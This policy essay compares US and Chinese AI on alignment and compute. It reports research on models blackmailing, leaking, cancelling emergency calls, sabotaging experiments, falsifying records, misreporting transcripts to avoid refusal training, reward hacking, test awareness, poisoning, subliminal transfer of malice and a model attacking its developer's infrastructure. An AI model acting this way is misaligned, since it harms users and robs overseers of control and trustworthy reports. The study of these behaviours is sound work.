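DeepSeek's newer models respond better to instructions, which matters because an army would write its own instructions. Telling DeepSeek V4 Flash not to jeopardise human safety reduced its blackmail rate from 95% to 10%. The same instruction reduced V4 Pro's rate only from 99% to 64%, but worked much better against leaks and the cancelled emergency call.

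These scenarios probably make the best American models look better behaved than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly identified the blackmail scenario as a test. Earlier Anthropic research showed that training on similar dilemmas can improve a model's test results far more than its behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used newer scenarios. In one, managers tell an agent at an AI company to continue an experiment it has objected to. In another, the founder of a failing company wants help hiding a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model. For six of the models, the table gives the number of runs in which each misbehaved.

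| Model | Country | Interfered with the experiment | Interfered secretly | Falsified company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 19 | 11 | 6 |
| Grok 4.3 | US | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 | China | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 11 | 1 | 17 |

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models. With only 20 runs, DeepSeek's 8 interferences are compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 61%. The researchers also refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on particular American models, so they may have missed the versions most likely to make the Chinese models interfere.

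The columns also measure different things. A model that secretly sabotages an experiment is defying its operator, but one that falsifies records for a crooked founder is doing what its user asked. A government would not want a model that sabotages its work in any role. It might want one that is willing to falsify records for a covert operation, but it would not want that model handling its own accounts.

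In one experiment, two Chinese models followed instructions better than Claude did. Lynch and colleagues showed models transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Claude had complied. They told the models that a truthful answer would help train future models not to refuse. Five Claude models gave the false answer, that Claude had complied, between 62% and 86% of the time, compared with 12% for DeepSeek V4, 14% for Kimi K2.6 and 11% for GPT-5.5.

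The test was harder for Claude than for the other models because the transcripts concerned surveillance and distress in AI systems, on which Claude models tend to express strong views. A stricter definition of compliance also sharply reduced the false answers, though several Claude models then often declined to answer. Still, the experiment suggests that training a model to care about ethics can make it less faithful to its operator. Anthropic may want this in some cases, but it is not the advantage Rosenblatt and Berg promise the Pentagon.

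The nearest thing to cross-country data on reward hacking is *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology software company LatchBio. LatchBio searched models' written reasoning on its benchmarks for phrases about graders, reference answers and the design of the test. It found them in about 61% of Kimi K3's runs, 28% of Claude Sonnet 5's, 10–14% of the GPT-5.6 models' and none of Grok 4.5's. Kimi K3 speculated about a grader even when the task did not mention one. In one run the top result was 17.49, but the model considered reporting 17.45, the value for the answer it thought the test's designer intended.

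Thinking about a grader is not the same as cheating, and LatchBio suspects that other models do it without writing it down. It also found that runs with such reasoning tended to score worse. But if the habit carries over to real work, it is a serious fault, because an analyst needs answers based on the data rather than on a guess about what she wants to hear.

Models that recognise tests make all these comparisons less reliable. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research measured this awareness with a version of Anthropic's misalignment test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to near American levels within a few months. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% for test awareness, and *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (The Next Web) gives 60% for Kimi K2.6 and 39%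 for Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead of DeepSeek at preventing some kinds of gross misbehaviour, but it does not show that American models in general serve their operators better than Chinese ones. None of these researchers tested Claude Gov or the models that the People's Liberation Army is building into its command systems, and comparing those would matter most in a war.

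### What China is doing about safety

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes technical research on frontier AI safety as well established in the United States and newer in China (*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, 2026). He thinks China has done more than any other country to regulate AI. Chinese developers must register their models and put them through testing. The early rules were mostly about controlling information online, but regulators have since used the same system to require labels on AI-generated content and restrict companion chatbots, and they are starting to write safeguards for agents.

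In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued a second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which puts more emphasis on the risk of people losing control of AI. The framework is guidance, not law. It shows that official bodies in China recognise this risk, but not how much any developer does about it.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory does some of the most relevant research. In July 2025 it published tests of 18 models, covering seven kinds of risk, including deception, self-replication and AI research without human control. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated the work with eight Chinese and five American models. Its results resemble those of Western researchers. Contaminating just 1–5% of a model's training data with bad examples made it dishonest on unrelated subjects. Reminding agents to behave safely gave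 only superficial protection against reward hacking and the unsafe reuse of tools.

Chinese companies disclose much less about safety testing than American companies do. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released by mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and for nine by the day of launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which draws on a Reuters story. The companies may have run private tests, and the government may have seen the results, but foreign buyers have little public evidence for judging how safe the models are.

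This may be starting to change. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reported that DeepSeek had published a policy on systemic risk, with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax, another developer, withheld some capabilities from the public version of its M4 model and planned to offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. MiniMax said that M4 had broken modern encryption schemes and attacked the company's infrastructure during testing. Anthropic had earlier limited access to Mythos for similar reasons.

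This does little to support Rosenblatt and Berg's belief that Beijing funds alignment because it makes AI more capable. The $8.2 billion they cite belongs to the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. The Chinese government created the fund in January 2025 to invest in AI companies, with backing from a state fund for the chip industry. Some of those companies may do alignment research, but the fund is not an alignment programme.

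The Shanghai laboratory's work comes closer to Rosenblatt and Berg's idea. Liu and colleagues trained models to resist manipulation, which reduced the shift in the models' opinions by up to 62% without degrading general capabilities. This shows that one kind of safety work can be done with little loss of capability, but Rosenblatt and Berg's argument requires more than that. The researchers also describe safety as something to balance against capability, and as a global public good. Beijing wants AI it can control, but its stated reasons are risk and political order.

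### What buyers choose

If safer models sold better abroad, alignment could bring a country money and influence without any military use. So far, Chinese models have spread quickly despite their test results. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. The House committees, which obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, perform close to the frontier and can be freely customised. The committees also concluded that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

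Comparing this with the use of closed American models is difficult. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach many companies' models, open models from all countries handled about a third of the traffic in late 2025. Liu and colleagues note that closed models kept their lead in the most critical applications. But OpenRouter is a poor guide to large companies, many of which buy directly from a developer. A company that downloads a model and runs it privately may leave no sales record. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI, but that probably reflects how open-weight models make money more than how many people use them.

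Price explains much of the appeal of Chinese models. *Red Lines*, a 2026 CNAS report that the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published in translation, found Chinese models on OpenRouter for as little as one-seventeenth of the price of comparable American ones. Those prices are for a given amount of text, so a finished job can cost more if the model needs more text or more attempts. In CAISI's 2025 tests, one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best at a 35% lower average cost. Buyers who compare only list prices may therefore overestimate their savings.

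Openness matters to buyers apart from price. A company can retrain an open-weight model on its own records, keep the data in its own building, and go on using the model if the developer changes its terms. American open-weight models offer the same advantages. CAISI found that users downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, far less often than OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. So a Chinese developer cannot count on demand just because its model is open and capable.

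The lead of closed models in critical applications might mean that buyers pay for trust when mistakes are expensive. But closed American models are also the most capable, by roughly eight months in CAISI's estimate, and buyers may want the best model for important work. To separate the two explanations, we would need two models with similar abilities and prices but different reliability. Even buyers who care about safety would struggle to compare how safe models are. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (2026) found that the safety of frontier models varies with the language, the type of input and the method of evaluation, so a bank in Jakarta cannot rely on a score from tests in English.

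Governments are more likely than companies to reject a supplier over security. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, mainly because they worried about who could see their data. A perfectly aligned Chinese model would have been barred too.

The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese AI models to Huawei's network equipment. In 2012 another House committee warned that Huawei's equipment endangered American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The Homeland Security Committee wants Congress to act sooner this time, so it has reason to stress the similarity. Still, the history suggests that security concerns affect sales mostly when a government forces buyers to act on them.

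Foreign buyers also have to trust the supplier's government. The Chinese editors who introduced the translation of *Red Lines* point out that the United States restricted Russia's use of some American software after the invasion of Ukraine. A government with poor relations with Washington might prefer a less reliable model that nobody can switch off. Washington's treatment of Anthropic gives even friendly governments reason for concern, because it showed how quickly a political dispute can cut off access to an American model.

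Chinese developers could lose this advantage if they become less open. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A buyer that can get only a limited or remotely hosted Chinese model would have to trust its developer much as it would an American developer, and reliability might then matter more in choosing between them.

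## Whether alignment is as hard to copy as computing power

If American developers align their models better than Chinese developers do, the United States has an advantage only until China learns to do the same. Computing power is a useful comparison because the US government has tried to keep it from China since 2022 and has partly succeeded.

### Why chips are hard to copy

An advanced AI chip combines logic, which does the calculating, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the logic busy. Very few companies can make either. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the densest logic. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new plants by 2030, according to the research institute Epoch AI.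 All these companies are American or based in places friendly to the United States, so Washington has been able to restrict China's supply of chips, memory and chipmaking machines together.

SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has to work without the best chipmaking machines. Epoch AI doubts that China's own versions will be ready before 2030. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts China three to five years behind TSMC in making logic chips and three to four years behind the leaders in memory chips. Stolen blueprints would not close the gap quickly. As Lohn told Congress's commission on China, keeping a lithography machine running takes decades of experience, which teams of engineers carry in their heads.

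China also smuggles chips, but every chip has to cross a border. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to an estimate quoted in City Journal in 2025, smuggling accounted for about 10%, and possibly as much as 40%, of the training capacity China gained in 2024. Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, but would leave it far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get at home, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

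Renting restricted chips has been easier than smuggling them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use until a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. It is too recent to have had much effect on Chinese models.

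### How large the gap in compute is

In its May essay, Anthropic wrote that Huawei would produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both figures match the high estimate in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations. The high estimate assumes that Huawei will make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, double McGuire's central estimate. On the central estimate, Huawei would produce under 3% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

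Epoch AI reached a similar figure by estimating how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Huawei can get. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so Epoch AI converts both totals into equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip. Huawei's output is then 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at 3.8% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. This supports Anthropic's figure for 2026, which may even overstate Huawei's output, because only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made HBM. Many of the others depend on a stockpile of foreign HBM that should run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

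These percentages compare one year's production at two companies. They leave out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, chips from other Chinese designers, and everything that China has stockpiled, smuggled or rented. Estimates of the gap between the two countries are much smaller. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a threefold lead before accounting for the American chips' better quality. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives China about 15% of the world's AI compute and gives 10% to all countries other than the United States and China, which leaves the United States with 75%, five times China's share. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the lead at roughly tenfold.

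Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China would. By that estimate, an elevenfold lead is a cautious forecast for new chips, but it would take longer to build up across all chips in use if the lead today is only fivefold.

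China will need years to build what it lacks, but Washington could quickly give up much of its advantage by allowing chip sales. According to the same analysis, unlimited sales of the H200, an Nvidia chip from 2024, would cut the American advantage in new compute to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The Trump administration approved H200 sales in December 2025, though the Commerce Secretary told the Senate the following April that China had not bought any.

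### How RLHF reached China

Nobody controls the supply of alignment methods the way ASML controls lithography. A method can spread quickly once its inventors publish it, as RLHF did.

In March 2022, OpenAI published a paper describing its three-step version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), including how many prompts it used and how it combined the terms in the reward. ChatGPT followed in November and showed how useful the method was. In March 2023, a year after the paper and less than four months after ChatGPT, the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Tsinghua University released ChatGLM-6B, an open-weight chatbot whose release notes listed RLHF among its training methods.

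Later alignment methods also spread from American to Chinese developers. In May 2023 researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. DeepSeek reported using it less than eight months later, in January 2024. In December 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported using that approach for its V3 model.

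American laboratories also adopt Chinese methods. In February 2024 DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO, which scores each answer against a group of other answers to the same question, so developers don't need to train a second model to predict the scores. Within a year, the Allen Institute for AI, an American laboratory, had used it for one of its open models.

These intervals are upper limits on the time it took to copy each method, because a developer may use a method for months before saying so, or may not want it at first. They also measure only when a developer adopted a method, not when it became good at using it. DeepSeek had long used preference training when its V3.2 model did so badly on the blackmail tests. DeepSeek may have cared less about such behaviour than OpenAI and Anthropic did, or it may have lacked some skill they had. The first explanation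 is easy to believe about refusing criminals, which brings in few customers, but it is less convincing about blackmail, because the victim is the company using the model.

### What distillation carries

Distillation lets a developer copy from a rival that publishes nothing, by sending the rival's model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. On the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast, Chhabra estimated the American lead at six to nine months and thought it would be around 18 months without distillation. Sasha Baker, who holds the same job at OpenAI, estimated the lead at about six months and added that China's researchers would have very capable models anyway. Both companies want the government to act against distillation, so they have reason to stress its effect.

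Much of the useful alignment in a model is visible in its answers, which show how it follows complicated instructions, asks for missing details or admits that it does not know something. Another model can learn to do the same by training on those answers. A developer can also use the leading model to grade the other model's answers, which replaces much of the work that contractors do in RLHF. So distillation probably copies most of the alignment that customers notice.

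Baker said on the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast that Chinese developers often copy a capability without the "safety stack" that comes with it. When they copy a model by collecting its answers, they choose which questions to ask and need not collect any refusals. Some safeguards are separate programs that monitor for misuse, so the answers don't contain them. The omitted safeguards mostly protect third parties. They matter a lot to the victims of a cyberattack but add little to the Chinese state's power.

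It is less clear whether distillation transfers a model's objectives. The leading model's answers cover only the situations it was asked about. A copy trained on them could learn a different rule that gives the same answers, as the coin-seeking agent did, and its developer might not find out until the copy met an unfamiliar situation.

Some traits can pass from one model to another through data unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model that it loved owls and had it write long lists of numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers alone. This training raised the share of the time that the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to about 60%. In a more worrying version, the numbers came from a model that earlier training had made malicious. The researchers removed numbers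 with sinister associations, such as 666, but the model trained on the remaining numbers still gave malicious answers about 10% of the time.

The effect mostly vanished when the teacher and the student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. If the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher, one sufficiently small training step towards the teacher's output, on any subject, cannot move the student's parameters away from the teacher's. The theorem does not apply to models that started from different parameters, which may store the same trait in quite different places.

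A Chinese developer that trains its own base model and distils Claude should therefore expect to get only what the text of Claude's answers conveys, not Claude's hidden traits, good or bad. Companies often use one of their models to train another with the same base, so both good character and hidden flaws can pass between models more easily within a company than between rivals.

American companies and officials have several ways to obstruct distillation, though none is reliable. Lohn notes that source code leaked from Anthropic in 2026 contained a routine for poisoning models trained to copy the company's product. It is unclear whether distillation breaks existing American law on hacking, copyright or economic espionage, and a Senate bill from April 2026 might not resolve this. The government can also limit who uses a model. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's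 most advanced models, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. This protects whatever is new in those models but reduces foreign sales.

### Staff, theft and open weights

A researcher who changes employers can take knowledge that no paper or set of answers contains, such as which approaches failed and what a training run looks like when it starts to go wrong. China has tried to recruit such people through the Thousand Talents Program and has pressured others through Operation Fox Hunt. Lohn adds that American policies have driven some foreign researchers away. But researchers who move lose their old employer's data, software and colleagues, and their knowledge of last year's models soon goes out of date.

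Someone who steals a model's parameters also gets its alignment. A stolen Claude would therefore go on refusing whatever Anthropic had trained it to refuse, though retraining could probably remove the refusals cheaply, as it can with open-weight models. But the parameters do not include the method for aligning the next model, so the thief would have to steal again to keep up.

An open-weight release legally lets anyone run the model, study it and build on it, but doesn't usually include the training data or training environments. Because the best open-weight models are now Chinese, such releases may transfer more from China to the United States than the other way. Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, so open releases could become less important.

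Know-how is becoming easier to steal. Lohn argues that companies are writing down their processes and institutional knowledge for AI agents to use, which puts knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads on servers. An alignment team that uses agents to run experiments will keep instructions, results and notes on failures in files. A hacker who copied those files could quickly learn what once required hiring many of the team's members.

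Some safety rules make theft harder, because the security that contains a dangerous model also protects it from spies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft.

### What is hardest to copy

Small details can decide whether an alignment method works. Anthropic's training on ethical dilemmas lost most of its benefit when researchers left out one step, so a rival that knew only the general idea would have gained little. Anthropic published this result, so rivals can read about it, but developers presumably know many similar details that they have never published.

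Large developers also keep most of their training environments private. These are the simulated workplaces and puzzles in which a model practises and earns rewards. A well-made environment has few loopholes for reward hacking, and finding loopholes takes a lot of trial and error. Internal evaluations are more useful when they are secret, because nobody can train a model to pass a test without having seen it or something like it. Large developers also have huge records of how people use their models, which they can search for signs of misconduct, and a company that copied Claude would not get those records.

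The value of practical knowledge of alignment is difficult to judge because outsiders cannot inspect what a company keeps secret. DeepSeek's poor results on blackmail are consistent with a shortage of such knowledge. So are those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did about as badly even though Google has enormous resources and is in the same country as OpenAI and Anthropic. If this knowledge spread easily, Google should have been able to close the gap easily, although it may have had other priorities.

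Military alignment would probably be the hardest kind to copy. If the Pentagon and a developer trained a model to deceive an enemy but never its own commander, they would not publish the method, Chinese laboratories could not send the model questions, and few people would know how it worked. China would have to steal the method or work it out independently. But the secrecy would also prevent outside researchers from looking for faults, which would be unusually dangerous in such a model.

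Automation may make experienced staff less valuable. Claude can already find training methods that fix some specific alignment failures, at least on benchmarks. If models become good at this, a developer with a capable model and plenty of chips could rediscover a rival's method without hiring anyone. A lead in alignment would then depend more on compute.

### Whether alignment multiplies compute

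Anthropic believes that better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of chips. It calls them "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". A developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find more improvements, and each improvement gets more out of every chip.

A better method multiplies the output of the compute a country already has. If the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 1, all equally productive, an American method that raises output by 20% changes the ratio of their output from 10:1 to 12:1. When China copies the method, its output also rises by 20% and the ratio returns to 10:1. To catch up through methods alone, China would need one that made its chips ten times as productive, and would have to keep it secret from the United States. According to Astral Codex Ten, neither country is likely to keep such a secret, since most advances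 soon spread to the other or get stolen.

On some tasks, RLHF could substitute for a lot of computing power. Raters preferred a small model trained with it to a far larger one trained without it. This gave a developer an advantage while its rivals lacked the method, but once everyone had it, developers with more chips could apply it to larger models.

Alignment is more like a requirement for delegating a task to AI than a multiplier of how much a state can delegate. If a state's system fails too often at a task, ten times as many chips would only let the state run ten times as many copies of a system it should not use for that task. RAND compares AI systems to remote employees and expects the country with ten times the compute to field ten times as many, but this is true only for jobs the country can trust them to do.

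Compute can partly make up for poor alignment, however. A state could run a second model to check everything the first one does. If the checking took as much compute as the work, a country with 10 units of compute would have 5 left for useful work, still five times as much as a rival that had 1 unit and checked nothing. The checks would have to catch the failures that matter, and monitoring is becoming harder. A country short of chips, such as China, has less compute to spare for checking, so it has more need of a model that behaves well without supervision. This gives China a practical reason to work on alignment, whatever it thinks about the risks of AI.

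### How much compute safety research needs

The other half of Anthropic's argument, that discoveries require compute, is less certain for alignment. Aligning InstructGPT and improving Claude's conduct both took very little compute compared with the models' original training. But that counts only the compute used to apply a method that works, and researchers may have tried many that failed before finding it. Some research also has to use the strongest models, because weaker ones may not be able to deceive a monitor or recognise a test. Showing that a model is highly reliable takes many trials without a failure, and each trial may be a long task.

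In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The starting case assumes shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. Anthropic's accounts give the safety figure some support, as safety took about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. Safety's share of the company's total compute was smaller, because research is only part of what Anthropic does.

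Safety research could have nearly 15% of the compute without slowing capability research if customers gave up 11.5% of the value they would have received during the scenario's 18 months. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning superhuman AI. A group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

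Gan assumes that extra safety compute brings diminishing returns:

*speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety's share ÷ 5%)*

The first half of the learning speed represents what a developer learns without dedicated compute, for instance by studying how its models behave in use. A developer that gave safety research no compute would therefore still learn at half speed. Doubling safety research's share of compute from 5% to 10% makes learning 21% faster, and raising it to about 15% makes learning 36% faster.

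In this formula, only the share of compute spent on safety matters, not the amount. A Chinese developer with a tenth of an American developer's chips would learn just as fast if both spent 5% of their compute on safety. If the amount mattered instead, the American developer would learn about twice as fast by the same formula (½ + ½ × √10 ≈ 2.1), and the Chinese developer would have to spend half its compute on safety to keep up. Gan chose these numbers for a scenario and did not estimate them from data, so nobody knows which version is closer to the truth. Even in the second version, a tenfold lead in chips brings only about a twofold lead in learning, and the Chinese developer could avoid much of the work by copying the American developer's results.

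### The two assets compared

| | Compute | Alignment methods |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be excluded | Any country that depends on the few suppliers, while their governments cooperate | Almost nobody after publication; rivals for a time if the method stays secret |
| Time to copy | Years; China is three to five years behind in making logic | Often under a year for published methods; unknown for secret ones |
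| Ease of theft | Smugglers have to move every chip | One file or one recruit can carry a method, but seldom all the skill behind it |
| Loss of value over time | Developers have trained frontier models on a generation of chips for about four years | Varies; RLHF is still in use, while reading a model's reasoning is becoming less dependable |
| Dependence on the other asset | More chips add little where nobody can trust the system | Each method is worth more with more chips, and testing it may take many |

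Quick copying reduces the advantage a country gets from a new alignment method. Suppose a method raises a country's useful output from AI by 20%, and its rival copies the method after six months. The country's advantage is 20% of six months' output, or 1.2 months' worth. If its ministries and companies need three months to start using the method, the advantage falls to 0.6 months' worth. By comparison, a country with the same methods as its rival but ten times the compute gains 5.4 months' worth of its own output over the rival in every six months that the gap lasts.

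Repeated discoveries could make a lead in alignment last. If a country found a new 20% improvement every three months and its rival took six months to copy each one, the country would always have two methods that the rival lacked. Its output per chip would stay 44% higher, since 1.2 × 1.2 is 1.44. Keeping this lead would require continued discoveries, which depend on the staff, environments and compute that are hardest to copy. A country that made one discovery and tried to guard it would lose its lead in six months.

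A temporary lead can also have permanent results. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with early access to its Mythos model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those bugs will stay fixed after China has an equally good model. An alignment method could have a similar effect if it let a government trust AI to repair its military networks six months before its rival could trust AI to attack them. But the government would have to install the repairs promptly. Lohn warns that attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it corrects, then break into systems that haven't been updated.

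## How much of a lead safety work uses up

A common objection to safety work is that it uses up a country's lead. While an American developer spends a month testing and fixing a model, a Chinese developer can spend that month catching up. Assigning chips and researchers to safety also leaves fewer for making models more capable. The resulting delay is in addition to any ability that safety training removes from a model.

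### Why a lost lead might not come back

Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, thinks a country that fell behind in AI might never recover (quoted in Thiessen's 2026 Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?*). During the Cold War, the United States could have answered a Soviet lead in missiles by building missiles faster. Brose thinks AI is different because each generation of models helps to build the next. The country with better models would also improve them faster, so its rival would fall further behind however hard it worked. He wants developers to be as careful as they can without slowing down. Anduril sells AI-driven systems, so it has a stake in the race.

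Self-improvement would make a given lead more valuable. If AI doubles in capability every year, a country six months ahead has AI 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If the doubling time falls to three months, the same six months make its AI four times as capable. But a rival on the same path still reaches each level of capability six months later. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use it to hold the rival back, or keep improving in ways the rival could not match.

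American models have led Chinese ones since 2023 without pulling far ahead, probably because copying is easy. This is weak evidence about the future, because AI did little of the research for most of that time. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it is less clear how much this would speed up progress in AI capabilities.

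If Brose is right, the date of a slowdown matters as much as its length. A month's delay just as AI takes over AI research would reduce a lead far more than a month's delay in 2024. Skipping safety checks would also be riskier at that point, because a hidden flaw in one model could carry over to its successors.

### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, with closed ones and found an average gap of four months.

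CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI had committed in advance to nine benchmarks in five fields, including two that developers could not have trained on. Committing in advance mattered because V4 looked roughly equal to the American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report.

The British institute AISI tracks the gap on cyberattack tasks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since July. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well as Anthropic's June model Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks.

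| Estimate | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models on cyberattack tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Officials at OpenAI and Anthropic have given similar figures of six to nine months.

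Headlines often report the gap between American and Chinese models in percentage points, which can make it look very small or very large. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the best models from the two countries 2.7% apart (Caixin Global, 2026). Three months later, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In October, its successor beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index of general ability (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). None of these results gives a lead in months, and together they suggest that the lead depends considerably on the task.

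Even estimates in months depend on the method. Developers release models in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains that an analyst can measure the gap from the next American model above, from the next one below, or between smooth lines drawn through each country's results. Epoch AI puts the 2026 gap at four months, or 8 points on its index. It also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Either the frontier sped up in 2026 or the two methods measure different things.

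These figures compare only models that the testers could use. If Chinese developers are withholding their best models, as Anthropic believes, the real lead is shorter. Four to eight months is a reasonable working range for the lead in 2026.

### What a slowdown costs

If safety work slows American progress by 10% for a year, the United States loses 1.2 months of progress. That is 30% of a four-month lead or 15% of an eight-month one. If the two countries would otherwise advance at the same speed, the time until China catches up is the lead divided by the slowdown.

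| American slowdown | Time to lose a 4-month lead | Time to lose an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 years | 33 years |
| 10% | 3 years 4 months | 6 years 8 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 16 months |
| Complete stop | 4 months | 8 months |

So the United States could afford a small slowdown for years, but it could not afford a long pause on its own.

The table is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that China keeps its pace when America slows down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data, and those from America through smuggling, distillation, espionage and the like. If America slowed down, China would have less to copy. Suppose a third of China's progress depends on America's. A 10% American slowdown would then slow China by about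 3%, and the lead would shrink by 0.8 months in a year instead of 1.2.

The United States could also use its larger supply of chips for some of the safety work. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the country has nine times as much AI compute as China, but American companies divide it among themselves, so a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Experiments do not all run in parallel, so Parrack expects the extra compute to make research only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, roughly the square root of 3.5. By this estimate, the American laboratory could match its rival's speed with less than a third of its research compute and use the rest for safety and security.

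This seems somewhat optimistic. If American laboratories did research almost twice as fast, their lead should have been growing, but AISI's figures show it shrinking on cyberattack tasks. Copying may explain the difference. If so, better security would help the lead more than faster research would, and Parrack argues that a slower pace would give laboratories time to improve their security.

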